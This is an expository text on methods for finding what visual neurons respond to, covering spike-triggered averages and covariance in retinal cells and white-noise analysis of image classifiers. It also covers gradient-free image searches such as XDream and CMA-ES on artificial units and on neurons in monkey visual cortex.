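In an experiment, the important direction could be any pattern of light across the squares, so the experimenter computes the covariance matrix, a table of how every pair of inputs varies together, for the stimuli before spikes. The experimenter then subtracts the matrix for all stimuli. The eigenvectors of the difference are the patterns along which the spread has changed. A positive eigenvalue means that spikes tend to follow a wider range of values along that pattern, as for x1 here, and a negative one means a narrower range. If the response depends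 on only K patterns, at most K eigenvalues differ from zero, apart from sampling noise. When there are several patterns, the method finds the space they span, and any set of axes for that space is equally valid.

A simulation in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* shows that the average can fail badly. When computed from 120,000 random stimuli, the average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true weights of a linear-nonlinear unit, but only 0.061 with those of a unit that responded to the square of its weighted sum. With the same number of stimuli, the leading pattern from the covariance method had a correlation of 0.989 with the second unit's weights.

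### Cells that change from ON to OFF

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, did the third small experiment on real cells. They recorded from the retinas of six mice and two axolotls, a kind of salamander, while flashing photographs for 300 milliseconds each. They added faint random checkerboards to some photographs, using a different one for each presentation. The average of the checkerboards added to a photograph, weighted by the spikes each evoked, estimates the gradient at that photograph. They call this average the local spike-triggered average.

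The checkerboards had to be faint enough to keep the estimate local but strong enough to affect the spike count, the same compromise as in choosing the size of a nudge. After a calibration experiment, the researchers set their strength at 12.5% of an ordinary checkerboard's for mice and about 3% for axolotls, which changed the firing rate by roughly 1.5 spikes per second. Faint noise also helps because, wherever the response is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the average points along the gradient even if the noise isn't Gaussian.

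The photographs all had the same average brightness and contrast, and the researchers interleaved them to keep the retina from adapting to any one. They used seven or eight photographs as backgrounds in mice and four in axolotls.

Local averages were detectable in 443 of 634 mouse cells and 48 of 50 axolotl cells. Most agreed with the cell's ordinary spike-triggered average. But about 14% of mouse cells and 17% of axolotl cells reversed polarity, meaning extra light raised their firing rate on one photograph and lowered it on another. In some cells the sensitive area also moved.

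Only 39% of these cells responded roughly equally when the whole field brightened and when it darkened, so they were not simply the cells already called ON-OFF. The ordinary average also showed a clear ON or OFF preference in every ON-OFF cell that reversed. Still, every reversing cell that Goldin and colleagues classified further responded at least detectably to both kinds of flash, and none of the purely ON or purely OFF types reversed. The experiment used so few backgrounds that it may also have missed cells that would reverse on other photographs.

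### Comparing measured gradients with a model's

Goldin and colleagues also fitted two models to the cells' responses to 2,910 photographs without checkerboards. One was a linear-nonlinear model. The other was a two-layer convolutional network, with four filters shared by all the cells in a recording, followed by a separate weighted combination for each cell. They then computed each model's gradients by backpropagation and compared them with the local averages from the tissue.

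The linear-nonlinear model could not reproduce the reversing cells. By the chain rule, its gradient is N′(w·x)·w. If N never decreases, its slope N′ is never negative, so the gradient can grow or shrink but can't reverse. Replacing N with a square would allow a reversal but couldn't move the sensitive area. The convolutional network can do both, and its gradients resembled the measured averages much more closely. Its advantage was very clear in mice but only just significant in axolotls, where there were fewer averages to compare. Neither model was trained on the faint checkerboards.

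The network also predicted responses to new photographs better than the linear-nonlinear model did. For the reversing cells, it explained 60% of the predictable variation in mice, compared with 43% for the simpler model, and 73% in axolotls, compared with 48%. The local averages show that the simpler model gets the direction of the gradient wrong, which these scores alone would not show. An earlier model of the retina by Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already produced gradients that changed polarity, but Goldin and colleagues point out that nobody had measured them in the cells.

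The researchers found a possible cause in the fitted network. Some of its four filters behaved like ON bipolar cells, which signal increases in light to the ganglion cells, and others like OFF bipolar cells. Reversing cells used both kinds of filter, and the model's cells stopped reversing when the researchers removed the ON filters. They then did the equivalent in mouse retinas with L-AP4, a drug that blocks signals from the light receptors to the ON bipolar cells.

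In the 26 reversing cells tested, only 4% of the ON averages remained after the drug, as predicted. But only 26% of the OFF averages remained, and the drug should have spared those. Goldin and colleagues attribute this loss to the length of the experiment, because ganglion cells become less sensitive after many hours. The difference between 4% and 26% is statistically significant (p = 0.002), so the drug probably removed ON responses selectively. A recording of the same length without the drug would show how many averages disappear on their own.

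The network also helped investigate what a reversing cell computes. Measuring a local average takes many presentations per photograph, whereas the network gives a gradient for all 2,910 photographs with very little computation. In many reversing cells, these gradients pointed away from a uniform grey, towards brighter for bright images and towards darker for dark ones. This is the behaviour of x1², extended to many pixels. A cell that adds up squared differences from grey responds to local contrast, and a simple contrast model of this kind reproduced 79% of the variation in the network's responses for mouse cells and 78% for axolotl cells.

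The researchers fitted the contrast model to the network's gradients, so the model's agreement with the network is weak evidence about the retina. They tested the model more directly by showing photographs and their negatives. If a cell responds to contrast, swapping black and white should reverse its local average. Among 39 reversing cells, 57% reliably did so. The network predicts that 54% of the modelled mouse cells and 66% of the axolotl cells would reverse for some photograph in the larger set. These shares are far higher than the measured ones, but the researchers had no local averages for most of those photographs.

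A single preferred stimulus would be misleading for a cell like this, because the cell would look like an ON cell if the search ended at a bright spot and an OFF cell if it ended at a dark spot. Local gradients measured at several images show that the responses to bright and dark spots are both part of one response to contrast. Surrogate models such as the convolutional network have a larger role in studies of the visual cortex.

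### Spikes, dimensions and the wrong kind of noise

The main limitation is recording time. With σ = 1, each entry of the spike-triggered average has a random error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of spikes. Suppose a cell behaves like the first small case, but its preferred pattern is spread over all 11,520 numbers of Chichilnisky's display. The correlation between the average and the true pattern would be about 0.35 after 1,000 spikes, 0.76 after 10,000 and 0.97 after 100,000. Restricting the analysis to the few squares in the cell's receptive field would greatly reduce the number of spikes needed.

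The retina can supply this much data because the frames are shown so quickly. For the ordinary averages, Goldin and colleagues showed a checkerboard for 40 to 60 minutes at 30 frames per second, or 72,000 to 108,000 frames. Recordings in which each image stays on the screen longer allow far fewer frames.

The covariance method needs still more data. Its matrix has 500,500 different entries for 1,000 inputs, which *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* (Sharpee, Rust and Bialek) puts at the upper end of the typical range. After finding the relevant patterns, the experimenter still has to measure how the response depends on them. With ten levels per pattern, three patterns make 1,000 combinations and six make a million. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (Rajan, Marre and Tkačik, 2012) puts the practical limit at about three patterns, although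 researchers have identified as many as 14 when they did not try to map the full response.

Recording more spikes doesn't correct the estimate if the cell breaks the method's assumptions. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and resets to zero after each spike. They knew how the neuron weighted past input, but the spike-triggered average gave a different curve, because each reset erases the effect of earlier input and so the effective weights depend on when the previous spike occurred. With the covariance method, they found more patterns as they added data, but none matched the true weights. They recovered the right curve only by analysing spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence and separating out the effect of the silence.

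The noise must also have the right distribution. Many experimenters use black and white squares for their higher contrast. Suppose a cell fires whenever 2·x1 + x2 is positive, and each input is either 1 or −1. The sign of x1 always decides whether the cell fires, so it fires for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the average is (1, 0), as if x2 had no effect. Gaussian noise would give the correct direction, (2, 1), because x1 is sometimes small enough for x2 to decide. Chichilnisky notes that black-and-white noise is safe for some cells, including those whose response is proportional to the weighted sum when that sum is positive. It also works when a cell's inputs blend many frames together, since a sum of many random values is nearly Gaussian.

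Natural images raise the same problem, and experimenters can't make them Gaussian. Sharpee and colleagues propose searching for the pattern that carries the most information about whether the cell fires, a criterion that holds for any set of stimuli. Their program uses gradient ascent, but this gradient describes how the information changes with the candidate pattern. The program computes it from recorded stimuli and spikes, without access to the cell's connections. They tested the method on simulated neurons.

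### White noise for artificial networks

The same analysis works on artificial networks, where backpropagation can show what the analysis misses. SmoothGrad, a common way of explaining a classifier's decision, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs backpropagation on each noisy copy and averages the gradients. By Stein's identity, the same quantity can be estimated from forward passes alone, by weighting each noise sample by the network's response and averaging. A local spike-triggered average does this with a living cell's spikes, so it is close to a SmoothGrad map of that cell.

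Estimating the gradient without backpropagation takes many patterns. For a linear unit with d inputs, one backward pass gives the weights exactly, whereas averaging over n noise patterns gives a relative error of about √(d/n), even if the unit has no noise. A million patterns would leave an error of about 3% for a 28 × 28 greyscale image but 39% for a 224 × 224 colour image. Reducing the error for the colour image to 10% would take about 15 million patterns, while finite differences would give the exact answer with about 150,000. White noise is the better method for cells with variable responses, but finite differences are better for a noiseless linear unit.

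Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, showed a million random patterns to each of several small image classifiers and computed averages for units in different layers. Many of the averages looked like oriented edges. They report that the averages were exactly the same as the networks' learned filters. Chichilnisky's proof predicts this for the first layer, because each unit there applies one filter and then a simple nonlinearity. A deeper unit has no single set of pixel weights to compare its average with, and the average shows only the mean gradient over noise.

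In one network, Borji and Lin had to replace relu with tanh, a smooth function that also produces negative values, because some filters were dead with relu. If a unit never responds to the noise, there is nothing to average. They left the covariance method for later work, so their averages would also miss units that respond equally to a pattern and its opposite.

Borji and Lin also tried a version that needs only the network's final answer. They fed white noise to a classifier that was 99.2% accurate on real handwritten digits, then averaged the noise images it assigned to each class. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and rough shapes appeared after about 10,000 images. The network labelled most of the noise as 8. To test how informative the averages were, they assigned each real digit to the average it matched best. This was correct 25.8% of the time, compared with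 10% for guessing.

For logistic regression, a simpler classifier with one set of weights per digit, the templates reached 47.6%, while the actual weights reached 83.8% when used the same way. Even for such a simple system, a million labelled noise images gave much less information than direct access to the weights.

The method did much worse on classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin used a million random images, made by combining wave patterns in proportions learned from photographs. The best network, ResNet-152, assigned none of these images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no template. The remaining templates were right only 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The images were also much smaller than the ones the network was trained on, which may have lowered the score.

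More realistic noise can reduce the number of images needed. For handwritten digits, the combined wave patterns raised the templates' accuracy from 25.8% to 35.5%, with a million images in each case. When Borji and Lin drew their images from a briefly trained image generator, about 100 were enough to produce recognisable averages. But the generator had learned from real digits, so its images already contained faint digit shapes, and some of what appeared in the averages may have come from the generator rather than the classifier.

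## Simulated neurons: the cost of searching without gradients

White noise shows how a cell responds on average to random patterns. An experimenter can also search directly for the cell's preferred stimulus, using its responses to choose the next images. Such a search is hard to judge on a living cell, because nobody knows the cell's best stimulus and few recordings last long enough to repeat the search with another method. It is easier to judge on a unit in an image classifier, because a researcher can treat the unit as a black box during the search, then compare the result with the unit's responses to a million photographs.

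### The XDream loop

XDream, the program that Xiao and Kreiman tested in this way, starts with 20 random latent codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers. It then repeats four steps:

1. An image generator turns each code into an image.
2. The target unit responds to each image.
3. A search algorithm receives the 20 codes and their 20 responses.
4. From these numbers alone, the algorithm proposes 20 new codes.

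Each round is a generation, and 500 generations make 10,000 evaluations.

The generator belongs to a family called DeePSim, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained to reconstruct a photograph from the activations of 4,096 units in a late layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network. XDream gives the generator its own 4,096 numbers in place of those activations.

The experimenter knows the generator's weights but still can't use backpropagation, because the backward pass would have to start from the rate at which the neuron's response changes with the image, which is unknown. Anh Nguyen and colleagues knew this rate in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) because they studied artificial units, so they could use gradient ascent on the codes of a similar generator.

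### Why search codes instead of pixels

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 37 times as many numbers as a generator's code. Random changes to pixels also produce speckle, while a random change to a code alters many pixels together, bending a contour or changing the colour of a patch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the same reason for using a generator with gradient ascent.

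Xiao and Kreiman compared eight DeePSim generators, each based on a different layer of the classifier, with a search over raw pixels. The pixel search worked poorly for units in most layers, but it worked as well as the generators for units in the second layer, which prefer simple patterns. Most generators based on the fourth layer or later performed about equally well.

However, the search can find only images that the generator can produce. To test how restrictive this is, Xiao and Kreiman replaced the unit's response with a measure of how closely each image matched a chosen target picture. Within 10,000 evaluations, XDream found recognisable versions of targets that included NASA images and museum pieces. Matching a target is easier than studying a unit, because the matching score has a single best answer by construction, while a unit's response may have several peaks. Xiao and Kreiman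 also built artificial units with a known preference, such as horizontal lines in the centre and vertical lines around them, and XDream recovered the pattern.

DeePSim may have an advantage on these tests because it was itself built from a classifier. Xiao and Kreiman found that it also worked on networks with other architectures and on one trained to recognise scenes. But these were all convolutional classifiers, which tend to develop similar internal features. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that DeePSim might suit such networks unusually well.

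### One generation of each algorithm

A code of two numbers is enough to show how the search algorithms differ. Suppose the response is 4 + 2·z1 + z2, a formula the algorithm has no access to. The current generation has four codes, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with responses of 6, 5, 3 and 2.

A genetic algorithm makes new codes by combining the best old ones. XDream's version gives each code the weight exp(s·(y − y_min)/SD), where y is the code's response, y_min and SD are the minimum and standard deviation of all the responses, and s sets how strongly selection favours the best codes. With s = 2, the usual setting in Xiao and Kreiman's 2019 experiments, the four codes have probabilities of about 76%, 22%, 2% and 0.5% of being drawn as a parent. Each new code takes half its numbers from one parent and half from the other. A child of (1, 0) and (0, 1) could be (1, 1), which gives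 a response of 7, higher than either parent's. It could also be (0, 0), which gives 4. The algorithm then mutates half of the numbers by adding small random amounts.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) keep a single centre, here (0, 0), and scatter codes around it at random. The algorithm multiplies each displacement from the centre by the score it earned and adds up the results:

6·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1) + 3·(0, −1) + 2·(−1, 0) = (4, 2).

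This points along the true gradient, (2, 1), and the centre moves in that direction. By Stein's identity, the method estimates the gradient averaged over the cloud of codes, just as a local spike-triggered average does with pixels. NES also widens the cloud if codes far from the centre score better than those near it, and shrinks it if they score worse.

The finite-difference method in XDream is similar. It moves the whole code at once, rather than changing one number at a time, by a small distance in a random direction and the same distance in the opposite direction, then uses the difference between the two responses. On these four codes, it finds the same direction as NES.

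CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also scatters codes around a centre but uses only their ranking. It discards the worse half and moves the centre to a weighted average of the rest. With the logarithmic weights that *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) uses in its own variant, the best code gets 80% of the weight and the next gets 20%. The new centre is (0.8, 0.2), where the response is 5.8. CMA-ES then adjusts its step size according to how far the centre has moved in recent generations. It also updates a covariance matrix, which can spread the codes further in directions that have worked well.

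### What 10,000 evaluations found

One output unit of CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet, had learned to detect goldfish. Its strongest response to 10,000 random photographs was 30.67. Its strongest response to any of the 1.4 million photographs in the collection was 40.55, to a picture of a goldfish. Xiao and Kreiman's search with the genetic algorithm raised the response to 72.42 in 10,000 evaluations, and most of the increase came in the first 6,000.

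The search was repeated on 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, XDream's images typically activated the units more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs did. The exceptions were early layers of two Inception networks. Showing more photographs raises the best response only slowly, roughly with the logarithm of their number.

These scores compare XDream with photographs, so they don't measure how close it came to a unit's maximum. For at least some units, searching from a random start missed a good deal of the possible response, even though repeating the search from ten random starting points changed the final response by less than 10% on average. When Xiao and Kreiman started from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, the search ended higher in the later layers. In the output layer, with one way of converting photographs to codes,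 the final response rose by about 0.35 times that of the best photograph with each step up in starting photographs, from the worst to middling ones and from middling ones to the best. With another way, the gain was only 0.06.

### Noise changes the ranking

Without noise, no algorithm was best in every layer. The genetic algorithm beat finite differences and NES in CaffeNet's second and fourth layers, but did worse than both in the sixth layer and in the output layers of two networks.

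Xiao and Kreiman then replaced each response with a random spike count that averaged about 20 for a good stimulus, which is realistic for a cortical cell. The genetic algorithm was now at least as good as the other methods in all five layers tested. NES roughly matched it in the two output layers and did worse in the other three. Finite differences did worse in every layer and often failed to find a good stimulus.

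Finite differences fail here because the spike counts are noisy, which is also why nudging a living cell takes many measurements. At this noise level, measuring a true difference of one spike to within half a spike takes about 160 pairs of counts. Xiao and Kreiman let every algorithm repeat images and average the responses, which meant trying fewer different images. In the 2019 experiments, only finite differences benefited from this.

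Larger steps make differences easier to detect, but Wang (2023) points out in the dissertation *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* that if the images in a generation are too different, they may lie on separate peaks. A step towards their average may then not help the search. Wang therefore treats the spread of the codes as the key setting.

The genetic algorithm also performed worse with noise. In CaffeNet's output layer, it was no longer reliably better than 10,000 random photographs. It held up well in earlier layers, where XDream beat the best photograph for about half of the units even when a good stimulus evoked only five spikes.

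### Twelve algorithms and 3,000 evaluations

Recordings from monkeys often allow fewer than 10,000 evaluations. Wang and Ponce say a typical search uses 1,000 to 3,000 images and takes 20 to 40 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 images would take more than two hours. They therefore gave each of 12 gradient-free algorithms 3,000 evaluations per search. They tested the algorithms on units from five layers each of AlexNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial patterns, at three levels of noise.

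Since nobody knew the units' true maxima, Wang and Ponce divided each result by the highest activation any algorithm had reached for that unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.699. A simplified version, which adjusts the spread of each number in the code separately, averaged 0.677. The third-best algorithm scored about 0.35. Random search, which kept the best of 3,000 random codes, averaged 0.139, and particle swarm optimisation did no better. All 12 algorithms ran with their default settings, so some weaker ones might improve with tuning.

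The genetic algorithm was not among the 12, but Wang and Ponce compared it with three versions of CMA-ES in a second benchmark on 70 AlexNet units. This time they scored each search by the unit's response without noise. CMA-ES reached 1.96 times the genetic algorithm's average score on noiseless units and 1.46 times at the highest noise level, where the noise's standard deviation was half the response. The table gives scores for an early layer and the output layer. The Cholesky version of CMA-ES is a faster form, and SphereCMA is a variant Wang and Ponce designed afterwards.

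| Layer and noise | Genetic algorithm | CMA-ES (Cholesky version) | SphereCMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, no noise | 0.525 | 0.838 | 0.901 |
| Second layer, high noise | 0.406 | 0.565 | 0.548 |
| Output layer, no noise | 0.308 | 0.703 | 0.865 |
| Output layer, high noise | 0.228 | 0.328 | 0.316 |

In the output layer, noise cut CMA-ES's score by more than half and removed most of its lead. A better algorithm can make up for only some of the information lost when a neuron's responses vary.

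The best algorithm for artificial units might not be the best for living cells, so Wang and Ponce also compared the genetic algorithm with the Cholesky version of CMA-ES in 14 experiments on two monkeys. They mixed images from both algorithms in the same recording so that a drifting electrode or a tired animal would affect both equally. In two experiments neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the final firing rate was on average 44% higher with CMA-ES than with the genetic algorithm, close to the 46% difference for artificial units at the highest noise level. The sample is small, but the difference was consistent enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.00003).

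### Why CMA-ES worked

Covariance adaptation, which gives the algorithm its name and was the obvious explanation, did almost nothing. The covariance matrix for a code of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million different entries, far too many to learn from 3,000 responses. The standard settings therefore shrink the updates in proportion to one over the square of the number of dimensions. Wang and Ponce measured how far the cloud of codes had stretched by the end of a search. The ratio between its largest and smallest variance was 1.0002 for the Cholesky version and 1.003 for the original, where 1 means perfectly round.

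Much of the success seems to come from the way the steps shrank. In DeePSim, multiplying a code by a constant mostly changes the image's contrast, while changing the code's direction changes the pattern. The first codes point in random directions, at about 90 degrees to each other. As the centre moves away from zero, a cloud of codes of the same width covers a smaller range of directions, so the images in a generation become more alike.

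The final figures fit this account. The centre of the cloud was then about 395 units from zero, and each of a code's 4,096 numbers varied around it with a standard deviation of 2.31. A typical code was therefore 2.31 × √4,096, or about 148, units from the centre. Two typical codes would then differ in direction by about 0.50 radians, or 29 degrees, which is what Wang and Ponce measured.

The centre moves outwards even when the responses are pure noise, because the distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps. In a search driven only by noise, the centre ended up almost as far out, at 391. *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, a summary on Wang's website, describes this outward movement as an automatic way of tuning the step size. The search starts with large changes to the image and ends with small ones, whether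 or not it has found anything.

To test the explanation, Wang and Ponce built SphereCMA, which keeps every code at the same distance from zero, leaves out the covariance matrix and shrinks the angle between codes on a fixed schedule. Averaged over all conditions, it scored 7% higher than the Cholesky version, so covariance adaptation is unnecessary here. The schedule matters, since a version that shrank the angle along a different curve scored 0.546 instead of 0.596. However, SphereCMA's advantage came from noiseless units, and with noise it was no better than the ordinary versions. Something else in CMA-ES must help it cope with noise, but Wang and Ponce leave open what it is.

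### Fewer evaluations than dimensions

Estimating one gradient by slightly changing each number in a code in turn would take 4,097 evaluations, more than the budget of 3,000. *Gradientless Descent* (2019) notes that the number of evaluations gradient-free optimisation needs generally grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. Yet CMA-ES made good progress with fewer evaluations than dimensions.

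Part of the reason is that a search doesn't need an accurate gradient at each step. For a noiseless unit whose response rises steadily in one fixed direction, that direction can be estimated by weighting n random displacements by their responses. In d dimensions, the estimate's correlation with the true direction is about √(n/(n + d)). With a generation of 40 codes and 4,096 dimensions, the correlation is only 0.10, so most of each step is error. But the errors in successive steps point in different directions and partly cancel, while the correct parts add up. After 75 generations, or 3,000 evaluations, the correlation is 0.65. With the same number of evaluations, a search over 150,528 pixel values would reach only 0.14.

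Real units are not this simple, because their gradients change as the search moves. On the other hand, a few of the 4,096 dimensions change the image a lot and most barely affect it. Wang and Ponce showed this in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) by measuring how much the image changes when the code moves in each direction. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026), about 500 dimensions are enough to capture the variation in DeePSim's images. With d = 500, the formula gives a correlation of 0.93 after 3,000 evaluations. Random movement in the other 3,600 or so dimensions does little harm, because it leaves the image nearly unchanged.

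A search restricted to the 500 important dimensions needs fewer evaluations and ends with similar results. Ordinary CMA-ES has no information about which dimensions are important, yet its searches on artificial units tended to travel further along directions that change the image more. Among the 800 most important directions, Wang and Ponce found a correlation of 0.74 between the distance travelled and the logarithm of a direction's effect on the image. The evidence from living cells is much weaker, with a correlation of 0.32 in recordings from monkeys, compared with about 0.2 for searches driven by noise.

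*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) describes this kind of exception using an "effective dimension", which is found by raising a function's curvature in each direction to a chosen power and adding the results. With a power of 1, 4,096 curvatures that all equal 1 add up to 4,096, while curvatures that fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to less than 1.65 however many dimensions there are. The paper shows that far fewer evaluations are needed when the effective dimension is small.

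The units that Wang and Ponce examined have similarly uneven curvatures, with the largest they measured at least ten thousand times the smallest. The curvatures fall off fastest in early layers, whose units depend on few dimensions, and more slowly in late layers, which may be why the search is harder there.

The same pattern appears when researchers adjust a language model's weights without backpropagation. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), three gradient-free methods needed fewer steps to match ordinary training when the task had a lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent adjustments the task requires. This sometimes held even though the model had more weights.

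### The missing comparison with gradient ascent

Directly measuring what a search loses without gradients would require running gradient ascent on the same units through the same generator, which neither benchmark did. Wang and Ponce ran both kinds of search on artificial units for their 2026 article, but to compare DeePSim with BigGAN, which generates realistic pictures of objects. DeePSim's images activated the units more strongly with either kind of search. Wang's dissertation adds that the size of DeePSim's lead depended partly on whether the search used gradients, especially because of how BigGAN performed. No figure for the gap between gradient ascent and gradient-free search on the same units seems to have been published.

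The amounts of computation are easier to compare. Based on Baydin and colleagues' figures, one exact gradient takes about as much computation as three or four evaluations, so the computation used for 3,000 evaluations would be enough for at least 750 steps of gradient ascent.

In the benchmarks' tests on noiseless units in AlexNet's output layer, the genetic algorithm averaged 31% of the best known activation after 3,000 evaluations, and SphereCMA averaged 87%. SphereCMA also works without gradients, so most of the genetic algorithm's shortfall came from the algorithm and not from the lack of gradients. Both shortfalls are minimums, because the best known activation is only the highest that these gradient-free searches found. It is unknown how much higher gradient ascent could go.

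A fair comparison would also have to account for adversarial patterns, which can raise a unit's activation and can appear even in images made by a generator. Wang and Ponce included the adversarially trained ResNet-50 partly because such patterns are less likely to inflate its activations.

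## Monkey visual cortex: images evolved by a neuron's firing

Gradient-free search also works on neurons in awake monkeys. Most experiments have studied three cortical areas that help the animal recognise what it sees. Visual signals reach V1, the primary visual cortex, first, and many of its cells respond to edges at a particular angle. V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT) come later. Many V4 cells respond most strongly to curved outlines, and some IT cells respond mainly to faces, bodies or places.

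Experimenters can't rely on guessing what a cell in IT prefers, because it may be something nobody has thought to show it. White noise works well in the retina but has not given useful results in higher visual areas. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, attribute this failure to the cells' nonlinear responses. They instead used XDream, with a living neuron's firing rate as the score.

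### A recording session

The researchers first implant an array of electrodes in the cortex, typically 16 to 32 metal wires a few millimetres long on a ceramic base. The array stays in place, so they can record from the same spot on another day. Each electrode picks up spikes from cells near its tip. Sometimes one cell's spikes have a distinctive shape, and software can separate them from the rest. More often the signal mixes several neighbouring cells, so physiologists speak of recording from a "site". The researchers have to separate the spikes at the start of the session because the search uses the scores straight away. Sorting the spikes more carefully afterwards can't change which images were selected.

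The next step is to find the site's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which images affect its firing. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, flashed an image 2 degrees wide (roughly the width of two little fingers at arm's length) at random positions on a grid, about six or seven times per position. They fitted a smooth bump to the responses and centred the later images on its peak.

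During the search, the monkey looks at a small dot and earns drops of water or juice for keeping its gaze there. If its eyes moved, the image would fall on a different part of the retina and the score would mean little. In the most recent experiments, each image appears once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 150 milliseconds. The score is the neuron's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, which allows time for signals to reach the cortex.

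Wang and Ponce report that a typical search uses 1,000 to 3,000 images and takes 20 to 40 minutes. Much of that time must pass without images, since at four images per second even 3,000 would take only 12.5 minutes. The 2019 experiments lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking, and ran for up to 250 generations of 80 images.

Half of those 80 images came from the search, and the other half were reference images, such as photographs of faces and places, that stayed the same throughout. If an electrode shifts or a cell becomes less responsive, the responses to the reference images change too. A rise that appears only for the evolving images must therefore come from changes in those images.

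### Searches in inferotemporal cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches at IT sites in six monkeys. Each began with 40 grey textures made by the DeePSim generator. In every generation, the genetic algorithm kept the ten best codes and bred 30 new ones.

Responses to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. Responses to the reference images mostly stayed level or fell slightly. For one cell in a monkey called Ri, the search produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish area with small dark spots. Searches on other days produced similar images. Five of the ten photographs that drove this cell most strongly, out of 2,550, showed the head and torso of a monkey.

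The researchers also compared the strongest response to any evolved image with the strongest response to any reference image. The difference was significant in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference. The comparison is reasonably fair, because each generation contained equal numbers of reference and evolved images, so both kinds had the same number of chances to produce a high count by luck. But the reference sets held at most a few thousand pictures, and a larger collection might have contained better ones. Xiao and Kreiman could check 1.4 million photographs on artificial units, and the evolved images usually still produced stronger responses.

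At one site, photographs did slightly better than evolved images. The site responded most to pictures of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown, by about four spikes per second. The images evolved at this site looked somewhat like that person.

Ponce and colleagues tested whether an evolved image could predict a cell's responses to new photographs, since a high firing rate alone doesn't show that the image reflects the cell's preferences in general. They ranked photographs by how closely their activations in a late layer of AlexNet matched those of the evolved image, then chose the ten most similar, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar. They did this for three or four searches in each of three monkeys. Firing fell with each step away from the evolved image, by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second depending on the animal. The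 test was coarse, since the groups were far apart, but it shows that the evolved images carry information about responses to ordinary photographs.

The researchers also checked the method in V1, where physiologists already know what to expect. They ran six searches in a seventh monkey and mixed striped patterns at several angles in with the evolving images, using the responses to the stripes to measure each site's preferred edge angles. The mix of angles in the part of the evolved image inside the receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the site's measured preferences, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairings.

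### How complex the evolved images are

Rose and colleagues ran more than 250 searches in two monkeys, at sites in V4, in IT and on the border between V1 and V2. They used the evolved images to study how much detail in an image makes these neurons fire most.

The measure is the smallest share of an image's component wave patterns that can rebuild it, so it is higher for cluttered images than for plain ones. The table gives median values.

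| Images | Share of waves needed |
|---|---|
| Small striped patches, a standard stimulus for V1 | 0.001 |
| Gratings and line shapes | 0.010 |
| Shapes with curved outlines | 0.033 |
| First generation of a search | 0.033 |
| Final images evolved by neurons | 0.16 |
| Final images evolved by AlexNet units | 0.21 |
| Images from shuffled codes | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 0.49 |

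The shuffled codes control for DeePSim's tendency to produce images of a certain complexity regardless of the search. The researchers made them by randomly reordering the 4,096 numbers in codes from the ends of real searches. The neurons' images were simpler than the images from the shuffled codes, and simpler than the results of simulated searches that moved towards a random target code, which scored about 0.20. So the searches didn't just drift towards whatever DeePSim makes most easily. Rose and colleagues conclude that neurons in these areas prefer features about as complex as part of an object, which are more complex than classic laboratory stimuli and much less complex than a full scene.

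The exact figure of 0.16 deserves less weight. Most images were 2 to 3 degrees wide, larger than the receptive fields of many V1 cells, so some of the detail may have had no effect on the neuron. Most sites also mixed signals from several cells, so one picture may combine their preferences. Rose and colleagues therefore treat their values as upper limits. These problems may also explain why the measure did not differ consistently between V1 and IT, although the content of the images did. Images from V1 and V2 had more black and white stripes, those from V4 had more curves, and those from IT looked more like faces and bodies.

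They also tested for a link with behaviour by letting the monkeys look freely at 5,223 photographs. In one monkey, evolved images had a similarity of 0.47 to the patches it looked at and 0.42 to other patches. For images from shuffled codes, the figures were 0.44 and 0.39, the same difference of 0.05. The other monkey's results were almost identical. This measure therefore doesn't show that evolved images are specially related to what the monkeys chose to look at. A separate analysis gives better support for a link. A network trained to label image content found animals more often in the patches the monkeys looked at than in control patches, and more often in the evolved images than in their controls.

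### The same neuron with two generators

All these searches used DeePSim, which makes textured, dreamlike pictures. Wang and Ponce (2026) tested how much this choice matters by running two searches at once on the same site, one with DeePSim and one with BigGAN. BigGAN's codes have 256 numbers, half of which set the kind of object and half of which set details such as its size and angle. Its pictures look much more like photographs, but it is less flexible. When they tried to reproduce random photographs with each generator, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

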